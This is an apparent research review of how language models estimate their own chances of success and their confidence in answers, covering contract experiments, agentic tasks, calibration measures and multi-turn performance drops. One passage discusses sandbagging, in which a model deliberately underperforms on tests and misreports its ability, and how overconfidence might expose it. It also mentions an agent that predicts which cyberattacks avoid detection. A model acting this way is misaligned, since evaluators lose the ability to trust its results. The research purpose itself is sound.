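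The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and between 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models. If each model had stated its own average success rate on every task, GLM-5.2 would have scored 0.20 or better and the small models 0.25 or better. All three therefore did worse than a forecast that ignores the task. A model can't know its average in advance, so the comparison mostly shows how much overconfidence worsened the scores. Still, the models' stated probabilities need correcting before anyone uses them to decide which tasks to pass to a stronger model.

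### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In Barkan and colleagues' second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. It stated its chance of success on each contract before accepting or declining it. A correct solution earned one dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. Earlier contracts, solutions and results stayed in view, so the model could learn from them, but it did not find out whether it would have succeeded on the contracts it declined.

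To build the sequences, the researchers took 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used each of the $2^9 = 512$ possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable tasks in nine positions once, so the chance of success was exactly 50% at every position, whatever had come before. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced the tasks on which these two models' results differed from the earlier models'.

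If the true chance of success is $p$, accepting a contract earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

dollars. A model that believes its chance is 80% expects 60 cents from each contract, so it accepts all nine and expects $5.40. Since the truth is 50%, it earns nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the solvable half and earn $4.50.

All the models remained overconfident through the last contract, even though they would have failed half the tasks if they had accepted them at random. Some still learned to earn money. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profit rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved greatly, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models did not always do better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet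 models.

Accepting fewer contracts doesn't raise profit by itself. A model that accepts a share $t$ of the solvable contracts and a share $f$ of the unsolvable ones earns $(t-f)/2$ per contract offered, which is zero if it declines at random. Sonnet 3.5's profit rose without an improvement in AUROC, which can happen when a model that can already discriminate between solvable and unsolvable tasks raises its threshold for accepting contracts. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 70% confidence on all the rest. Its average confidence is 80% and its AUROC is 0.70. If it accepts anything above 50%, it takes every contract and earns nothing. If it requires more than 80%, it takes half of them and earns 20 cents per offer, with the same estimates.

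Barkan and colleagues looked for such thresholds. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the confidence level that best separated accepted from declined contracts, and these levels accounted for nearly all the decisions. They also found that every model was risk averse. For example, a model that requires 80% confidence before it accepts an even bet gives losing a dollar four times as much weight as gaining one. On this account, the models made roughly rational decisions based on wrong beliefs about whether they would succeed.

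The researchers take this as support for the view that stated confidence reflects what guides a model's decisions. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model wrote its percentage immediately before its decision in the same reply and may have made the two agree. Asking for the decision alone, in a separate call, would be a stricter test. The prompt also told models to decline any contract they were not confident about, so some of the apparent risk aversion may come from following that instruction.

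### Estimates during a long task

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues let models keep their reasoning. They gave ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in software projects. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, each running a command or some code, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventual success. The first estimate came after one tool call, so none was strictly in advance. The researchers told the models in the prompt that they were evaluating the accuracy of the estimates, not success at the task.

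The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task, but for most models they did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. In four of the ten configurations, all from OpenAI, the final estimates separated successes from failures significantly better than the first estimates did. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Configurations with reasoning did no better than those without.

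Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite pattern, with confidence falling as the work progressed. They used 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, on which GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 35% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. At a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through each task, a separate copy of the same model reviewed the work so far and estimated the chance of success. Opus's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate, and the other two models' estimates also fell. But the decline was not a useful warning of failure, since Opus's estimates fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 on tasks that failed.

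The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. The prompts may matter too. Kaddour and colleagues asked a reviewer to look for signs of confusion, which invites doubt, while Barkan and colleagues asked the working model itself. Running both set-ups on the same models would help separate these explanations.

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates of success before any work began, from a copy of the model that could read the code but not run or change it. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to tell easy tasks from hard ones. The AUROC of these early estimates was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Opus and 0.53 for Gemini. All three scores were slightly higher than those from another copy judging the finished work, but with 100 tasks the differences were not significant. If the pattern holds in larger samples, it would mean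 that a plausible-looking solution can mislead a model that had judged the difficulty fairly well beforehand.

Estimates made during a task also need careful scoring. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target at each step as the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, because several actions may be reasonable at any one step. It also warns against pooling estimates from different steps. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so an agent that lowered its confidence by one point per step, whatever happened, would give its lowest estimates mostly on tasks it failed, and pooling would make it seem able to predict failure. Barkan and colleagues avoid this problem by computing AUROC separately at each step, but their scores can still reflect a general sense of which tasks are hard.

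### Does the number reflect self-knowledge?

In the contract experiment, the models either all solved a task or all failed it, so a general sense of difficulty would have been enough to do well. To find out whether a model has special information about its own abilities, an evaluator has to compare the model's predictions of its own success with another model's predictions of that success.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made this comparison by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two models of similar size, to predict from an MMLU question alone whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Each model predicted both its own results and the other's, after training on roughly 10,000 questions labelled with whether the model being predicted had answered correctly. They measured confidence as the probability of the token "yes" rather than as a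 stated percentage. The AUROC on about 3,500 new questions was as follows:

| Model that predicts | Qwen2.5-72B's success | Llama3-70B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen is better than Llama at predicting Qwen's success, and slightly better at predicting Llama's. On average, self-prediction beats cross-prediction by about 0.013. For two pairs of smaller models, the advantage is 0.009 and 0.005. These differences are small enough to be noise. In a further comparison without training, Qwen3-8B best predicted whether each of five small models would be correct. Its AUROC for predicting Mistral-7B's success was 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral-7B predicted its own.

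Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness, and that a record of past performance is more useful for predicting it. Qwen3-8B predicted success from the question alone about two points more accurately when trained on the records of eight models together than when trained on one model's record. Their conclusion is fair for these models and for knowledge questions, but the test isn't very sensitive. If two models both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, any self-knowledge would be hard to detect. Scoring only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong would make the test more sensitive.

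A model's internal state may also contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 without answering the question. For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, predictions based on that rating were right 69.9% of the time, the same as always predicting the more common outcome. The other five did little better. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations as they began to answer reached about 75%. The classifier had the advantage of learning from marked examples, but the result suggests that a poor stated estimate doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information.

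In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained each of ten small open models to predict, before answering, how accurate it would be on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine or arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on new topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers then read confidence from the models' activations instead of asking for a number, which may account for some of the gain.

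The researchers compared this trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model puts on the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are on any option, right or wrong. With $M$ options and probabilities $p_j$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts everything on one option. A model that is firmly wrong has high consistency but low accuracy. If it puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01.

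The trained models' confidence followed accuracy most closely on questions similar to the training data, but followed consistency more closely as questions became less similar. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on new arithmetic questions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely when the questions were about science or medicine.

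Yax and colleagues call the first kind third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could learn the same thing from the model's record. They call the second first-person metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own state. The first kind fits well with what Xiao and colleagues found. It is less clear that the second relies on information only the model has. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so another model might predict the consistency of Qwen's answers almost as well as Qwen can. The cross-prediction test would show whether it does. Either way, training did not give the models a general ability to notice their confident errors. Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was far too high on many of the medical questions for which it reliably chose a wrong option.

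### Rating a whole task

People often want to know how well a model will do on a whole task, not just one problem. A hospital might want to know how well a model can predict diabetes from patient records before it has checked any predictions. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested whether models can estimate this themselves. They described 31 tables of data to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked each model to rate its skill at predicting one column from the others, once from 1 to 5 and once from 0 to 1, and to forecast the AUROC it would achieve.

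The three smaller models' ratings had little or no relation to their performance. GPT-4o's ratings had some, but even for GPT-4o, a simpler measure worked better: how widely the model's predictions varied. The researchers measured this spread over predictions for up to 1,000 rows of each table. It accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across the tables and 27% of the variation in Llama's. A model that gives nearly every patient the same probability is probably not telling them apart. Measuring the spread requires the model to make its predictions first, but it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

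Self-ratings may fail partly because a model's skill varies so much within a subject area. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict different columns of the same tables, only 19% of the variation in its performance was between tables, and the rest was between columns of the same table. A model's rating of itself as good with medical data would therefore be too coarse to be useful. The four models are old by now, and GPT-4o partly succeeded, so it is unclear whether current models rate themselves better.

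### Failures the method can and cannot detect

Asking in advance is a good way to find models that take on work they can't do, and the contract version also finds models that don't learn from their failures. These faults matter most when a failed attempt does harm, as when an agent changes a live system. Barkan and colleagues point out that the ability to predict failure also matters for misuse, because an agent that can tell which cyberattacks would fail, and so avoid detection, is more dangerous than one that tries everything.

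Barkan and colleagues also connect overconfidence to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model can answer 70% of the questions, believes it can answer 90%, and aims to score 60%. It would spoil a third of its answers, expecting to fall from 90% to 60%, but would actually score about 47%. They argue that evaluators could probably notice misses of this size, though this protection would disappear if calibration improved.

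GLM-5.2's estimate of 88% was good for a task it solved in 26 of 32 attempts, but an estimate made in advance can't identify which attempts will fail. To do that, an evaluator has to ask about a particular answer. Asking in advance also depends on the model reporting honestly, since a model that understated its chances and then failed on purpose would look well calibrated. A single estimate also doesn't show whether the model would give the same number if the question were worded differently, or after a user disputed it.

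These experiments also don't show whether models are worse than people at judging their own abilities. Barkan and colleagues had no human participants, because paying programmers to attempt the same long tasks would have cost too much. They cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models discriminated about as well as people, or better, on trivia and on identifying hand-drawn pictures.

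## Asking a model how sure it is of an answer it has given

A model's confidence after answering can in principle separate a good attempt at a task from a bad one, which a forecast made in advance cannot do. Evaluators commonly obtain this confidence in four ways. Two require the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is to ask the model directly. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a question and then, in a second step, rate its confidence in that answer with a whole number from 0 to 99. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model the question and its own answer, and had it pick a phrase instead of a number. The ten phrases ran from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and each covered a range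 of ten percentage points. Asking works with any model because a program only has to read the number or phrase in the reply.

The next procedure, P(True), also shows the model its own answer but asks whether the answer is true or false. The evaluator ignores the reply and looks up how probable the word "True" was as the next token. Dividing by the combined probability of "True" and "False" removes the share that went to other words:

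$$c = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

If a model shown "Canberra" puts 0.60 on "True" and 0.15 on "False", its confidence is 0.80. This procedure needs access to probabilities.

Agreement among samples doesn't. The evaluator asks the same question several times with some randomness in the model's output, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share that agree. Eight Canberras in ten give 0.8. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, also computed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, it is

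$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is 0 when all ten answers agree and about 0.50 for eight Canberras and two Sydneys. The price is ten answers for every question, plus a reliable way to decide which answers mean the same thing.

The fourth procedure uses the probability of the answer's own tokens, recorded as the model writes them. For a multiple-choice letter, the evaluator can use the raw probability or divide it by the total probability of all the listed letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* that the two versions gave calibration errors that differed by 0.149 on average over 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. In the most extreme case, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the adjusted one.

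Token probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers commonly rescale them, using a separate set of questions with known answers to choose the adjustment. In temperature scaling, they divide the scores behind the probabilities by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of the options. Kumaran and colleagues found that a constant of 4.1 worked best for GPT-4o, which turns odds of 99 to 1 between two options into about 3 to 1.

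### Do models act on their confidence?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence guides its behavior by giving it the option to abstain from answering. They ran four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B) on 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA, which they had converted to multiple choice with four options. In the first phase, the models had to answer, and the researchers recorded both token probabilities and stated confidence. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for declining to answer.

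GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. Given the choice, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. The researchers then modelled the chance of abstaining as

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C$ is the rescaled token probability from the first phase and $D$ is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 other runs. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The change was gradual, with ten more points of confidence lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty, of how easily a search could find relevant material, or of the question's topic and wording.

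GPT-4o's 77% threshold depends on the prompt, however. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, and added that it is better to be safe than sorry. A milder prompt would probably have produced a lower threshold. Confidence was also far from the only factor, since a statistical model using confidence alone had a pseudo-$R^2$ of only 0.106.

In the third phase, the researchers altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model's best answer was far more probable than the option to abstain and 25 on which it was only slightly more probable, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two sets. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high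 confidence, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

Kumaran and colleagues take this as causal evidence that confidence drives abstention. But they defined high confidence as a large lead over the option to abstain, and a model with a small lead is already leaning towards abstaining. They may therefore have found a direction for "abstain" and then shown that pushing the model along it makes it abstain. Their statistical breakdown, which attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers, has the same problem. A cleaner test would take the direction from a phase in which the model couldn't abstain.

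In the last phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated level, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Both this level and the confidence from the first phase affected whether the models answered. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. That is odd if stated confidence is simply an estimate of being right.

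### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran (2026) followed up this oddity in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without being told that a decision would follow. Each model was later shown its own answer and chose whether to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or to replace it with "I don't know". Four models ran without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four with it (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode). The tests ranged from multiple-choice SimpleQA to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered in their own words.

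For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

so a positive value means that the measure predicts what the model will do better than whether it is right. Stated confidence had an average gap of +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and answer format. For token probabilities, the average was indistinguishable from zero. The gap in stated confidence was about as large in reasoning models as in the others, and it persisted when Kumaran removed the cautionary sentence from the prompt.

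Stated confidence may predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, but that gap alone doesn't show that the confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on half its answers and 40% on the other half, and is right 80% and 40% of the time respectively. If it commits to an answer whenever its stated confidence is above 60%, that confidence predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.71. The gap is 0.29 even though the confidence is perfectly calibrated.

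Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could predict, and tested what was left. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been noise. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but did no better than guessing at predicting correctness (0.49). In the reverse analysis, token probabilities with stated confidence removed still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

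This is good evidence that stated confidence reflects something unrelated to whether the answer is right, but "commitment" may be too specific a name. The model rated its answer and decided whether to commit after seeing the answer, while the token probabilities came from when it was choosing. If the model misjudges an answer when rereading it, the same mistake can affect both the rating and the decision. P(True) would help test this, because it also comes from rereading but is measured using probabilities.

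The activations of Gemma 4 support Kumaran's interpretation. A simple classifier could use the model's activations immediately after the answer, before any prompt about abstaining, to predict its later decision whether to abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but could predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran also shifted Gemma 4's decisions by pushing its activations along a direction linked to stated confidence. This direction came from the phase without an option to abstain, which avoids the problem in the earlier experiment.

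Stated confidence still has some relation to the truth. In every combination, models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones. But a stated confidence of "95%" is better evidence that the model would stick to its answer than that the answer is correct.

Zhao and colleagues found something compatible with this. They took wrong answers from two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, replaced them with the right ones, and asked for confidence again. Confidence sometimes rose, as it should, but sometimes fell sharply. A model would behave this way if it rated an answer by how well it fit what the model would have written.

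### Famous subjects

Stated confidence also partly follows how well known the subject is. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, chose 200 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, half of them about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and half about those with the fewest. Eight model configurations from the GPT, Llama, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude families saw a document that contradicted the right answer. They reasoned about it, then rated their confidence in their final answer from 1 to 5 just before giving it.

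Confidence had a correlation of 0.305 with page views overall, but −0.005 among the obscure subjects. Typical ratings were 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, with no finer adjustment within either group. Among the obscure subjects, confidence had a correlation of only 0.134 with whether the model had known the fact before seeing the document, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. GPT-4o's ratings correlated more strongly with fame (0.31) than with knowledge of the fact (0.21), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's correlated about equally with both (0.38 and 0.39).

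If models know more about famous subjects, fame is a reasonable cue for confidence, and it will help separate right from wrong answers on a test that covers both famous and obscure subjects. It won't help with two questions about equally obscure people. The overall figures also mix different kinds of confidence, because one set of prompts required the models to answer only from the document, and those ratings reflect trust in the document.

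### Does the number survive a change of wording?

Researchers disagree about how stable stated confidence is. Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,000 factual and mathematical questions. The models expressed confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100; one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"; and a choice to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for passing. Before the experiment, the researchers set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and passing, and −0.069 between numbers and passing.

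Of the 15,000 confidence numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The numbers also didn't match the models' choices about whether to answer. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, and at a 90% chance it gains 0.7 points on average. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

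*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) found that confidence was much more stable in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 100 factual questions, the correlation between confidence under two wordings was 0.84 to 0.88. The 95% interval around 0.84 is about 0.77 to 0.89, so chance doesn't explain the difference from 0.126.

The two studies used different models and changed the prompt by different amounts. Kale's wordings were nearly identical. One asked the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the other asked it to accompany its answer with a confidence score in the same range. Results from other studies help to separate the two explanations.

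| | Similar wording | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Models up to 8B | From a decimal to a percentage: overconfidence moved by less than 10 points in four of five models (Karmakar and Chatterjee) | Number and labels: correlation of 0.126 (Ghosh and colleagues) |
| Larger models | Two requests for a number from 0 to 1: correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 (Kale) | Gemma 4 31B on MMLU-Pro: almost always 100 as a number, but informative labels (Kumaran) |

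How much a model's stated confidence changes depends more on how much the prompt changes than on the model's size. Small models give fairly steady average confidence when the request changes slightly, while a larger model can still answer very differently in two formats. When Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, was asked for a number on MMLU-Pro, it gave 100 more than 98% of the time. When it chose among ten labels instead, its answers varied enough to predict its later decisions.

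But the four cells don't all measure the same thing. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured average confidence, while Ghosh and colleagues measured how models ranked questions by confidence. A model that always states about 95% will have a steady average under any wording, even if its ranking changes completely. We also can't rule out that the choice of model affected the results. Kale's accuracy and calibration figures imply that, without web search, average stated confidence was at most about 86% for GPT-5 and 81% for Sonnet. So these models must have used more of the scale than the Qwen models did, which leaves more room for their confidence under two wordings to correlate.

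A slight rewording of a prompt can sometimes matter a great deal. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a given confidence, rather than asking them to state a number. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases, and with the one they selected, Gemma abstained on every question at a threshold of 100%. The missing experiment is to ask GPT-5 or a newer model for its confidence as both a number and a label on the same questions, then correlate the rankings.

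Web search may also affect stated confidence, though Kale's evidence for this is doubtful. Kale reports that models became overconfident when they could search, with Sonnet's ECE rising from 0.08 to 0.21. But Sonnet was right 86.8% of the time with search, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.13 of the 0.21. Either some of the error was underconfidence or one of the figures is wrong.

### Overconfident and unreadable replies

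Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, published in May 2026, reports the starkest overconfidence. They tested five small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on five benchmarks, with five versions of each prompt and 500 questions for every combination. On MMLU-Pro, where the models were right 16% to 29% of the time, their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities.

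These figures come from a hard test with ten options per question, so they don't show that small models overstate their confidence by 60 points in general. On the four easier benchmarks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, stated confidence was usually no worse calibrated than token probabilities, and sometimes better. Small models seem unable to lower their stated confidence when the questions get harder, much like the terminal-task models whose forecasts hardly changed with their ability.

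Under one paraphrase of the task prompt, a program could find a confidence to score in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on the film reviews, 0.6% on news classification and 4.6% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Under most other versions of the prompts, it could find one in more than 80%. An average over all versions would have been about 60% to 70%, which would look like a general weakness of Mistral and hide the near-total failure under that paraphrase.

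Leaving out unreadable replies can also bias the calibration score. If a model tends to write something other than a number when it is unsure, the remaining replies make it look more certain than it is. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded combinations in which fewer than 80% of replies were readable, and they recommend publishing the readable share for each one. A high readable share isn't enough, though. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the 7B Qwen model without instruction training gave a readable label at least 99% of the time, but it almost always chose "certain" or "no idea".

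Zhao and colleagues traced some of the overconfidence to a small group of components in the middle and later layers of their two 3B models. They reduced the models' ECEs on PopQA from 0.49 and 0.57 to 0.11 and 0.02 by shifting the activity of ten components. They assessed the result with calibration measures and the Brier score, so part of the gain may come from the models stating lower confidence in every answer, which would not make them better at flagging their errors.

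### Probabilities instead of words

A model that states useless percentages may still have useful probabilities. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten measures of confidence on 11 models with between 7 and 123 billion known parameters. Averaged over the models, three of the measures performed as follows on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on PopQA:

| Measure | SciQ ECE | SciQ AUROC | PopQA ECE | PopQA AUROC |
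|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

Both probability measures rank answers better than stated confidence does. Their calibration on PopQA is poor, but rescaling can correct that.

Xia and colleagues found only mild and inconsistent improvement with model size, which suggests that the largest models don't account for all of this. Karmakar and Chatterjee provide more direct evidence on small models. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.2-3B had an ECE of 0.085 from its token probabilities and 0.625 from its stated confidence. Token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence in all five models, though their ECE was still 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B. Self-evaluation from probabilities can therefore work reasonably well in a small model, but an evaluator has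 to check each model.

The advantage is less clear for reasoning models. Kumaran could compare the two measures in seven combinations of reasoning model and test, and stated confidence better separated right from wrong answers in four. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, before it writes the final letter, so that letter's probability reveals little about earlier uncertainty.

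When a model's probabilities are unavailable, its confidence can instead be estimated from how much its sampled answers agree. Ghosh and colleagues had every measure for 842 questions. On these, agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032), where resolution is the part of the Brier score that rewards separating right from wrong answers. Agreement also had a better overall Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) but a worse ECE (0.070 against 0.037). Stated confidence did well on ECE because, after rescaling, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%.

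### Errors that the number reveals and errors that it hides

An evaluator with an answer key can use any of these procedures to find confident errors, by selecting the answers with the highest confidence and counting how many are wrong. Uninformative certainty is even easier to find because it requires no key. If 87% of the confidence scores are 90 or higher, for example, the scores can't be used to sort most of the answers.

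It is harder to tell whether the confidence concerns the answer at all. Xia and colleagues simulated a measure that reports only how easy each question is and ignores what the model wrote. If the chance $q$ of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 between questions, and the measure reports $q$, then right answers have density $2q$ and wrong ones $2(1-q)$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2q\left(\int_0^q 2(1-r)\,dr\right)dq = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

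Its ECE is also practically zero. It would give the answers Canberra and Sydney the same number, yet by the usual scores it would be an excellent measure of confidence after answering.

A model's stated confidence changes little between different answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues had models answer the same question ten times and measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result for stated confidence was 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True). Rewording the instructions also hardly changed stated confidence, but a number that barely responds to anything will always look stable. An evaluator who wants to use confidence to choose between several answers to one question should therefore test whether it separates right from wrong answers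 to the same question.

Without an answer key, most of these measures can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write Sydney in all ten samples, give it a high token probability, and probably judge it true. Stated confidence has another problem, which Kumaran identified, in that a model may express confidence in an answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence for it. A model that states high confidence may also change its answer when a user disputes it.

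## The same task given at once or spread over several turns

Spreading a request over several turns can lower a model's score, even if the user never disagrees with the model. The size of this effect is hard to measure. If a model scores 85% on a multiple-choice exam and 60% on a conversation test, the conversation may have caused the drop, but the tests also differ in their questions and marking. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) raises this problem for tests of conversational search. Most of these tests ask their questions only in conversation, so the results don't show how many errors come from the conversation and how many from hard questions.

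Many conversation tests, including MT-Bench, consist of tasks that a model could do one at a time. In one such test, Laban and Hayashi had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence German documents into English, giving them either the whole document at once or two sentences per turn. Both models did at least as well with the sentences spread out. So using several turns doesn't necessarily lower a score if each turn adds work without changing what came before.

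### Cutting one instruction into pieces

To test models on the same tasks in both forms, Laban and Hayashi took instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks and split them into pieces, which they call shards. One of these instructions is a school maths problem in which Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60 for a snowball fight with his sister. The task is to work out how long he needs. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

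In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages add that he is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. Three hours is a sensible answer after the fourth message, but the fifth makes it wrong, and a model that gave it has to change its answer.

A language model proposed the cuts and reworded each piece as something a user might type, and the researchers then checked and edited every set by hand. The first piece always states the general aim, and the others should make sense in any order. Each instruction then has three versions:

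- full: the original instruction in one message;
- joined: all the pieces as a list in one message;
- sharded: the pieces spread over a conversation, at most one per turn.

The joined version is the control, which presents the sharded version's rewording in a single turn. If a model does well on the full and joined versions but badly on the sharded one, the rewording can't be the cause.

In the sharded version, a program grades every reply that contains a complete answer. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or no pieces of the task are left to give, and the model's best attempt determines its score. This scoring favours the sharded version because the model gets several attempts, but only one in each of the other two versions.

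### How far scores fell

Laban and Hayashi ran this comparison on 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used six tasks with 90 to 120 instructions each and repeated every version ten times, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models wrote Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solved maths problems, captioned tables and summarised sets of documents. Captions and summaries get a quality score from 0 to 100, and the other tasks are right or wrong. Averaging the published scores over the models gives:

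| Task | Full | Joined | Sharded | Relative fall, full to sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 | 30% |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 | 59% |
| Software tool calls | 90 | 89 | 51 | 44% |
| Maths problems | 87 | 86 | 60 | 31% |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 | 32% |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 | 36% |

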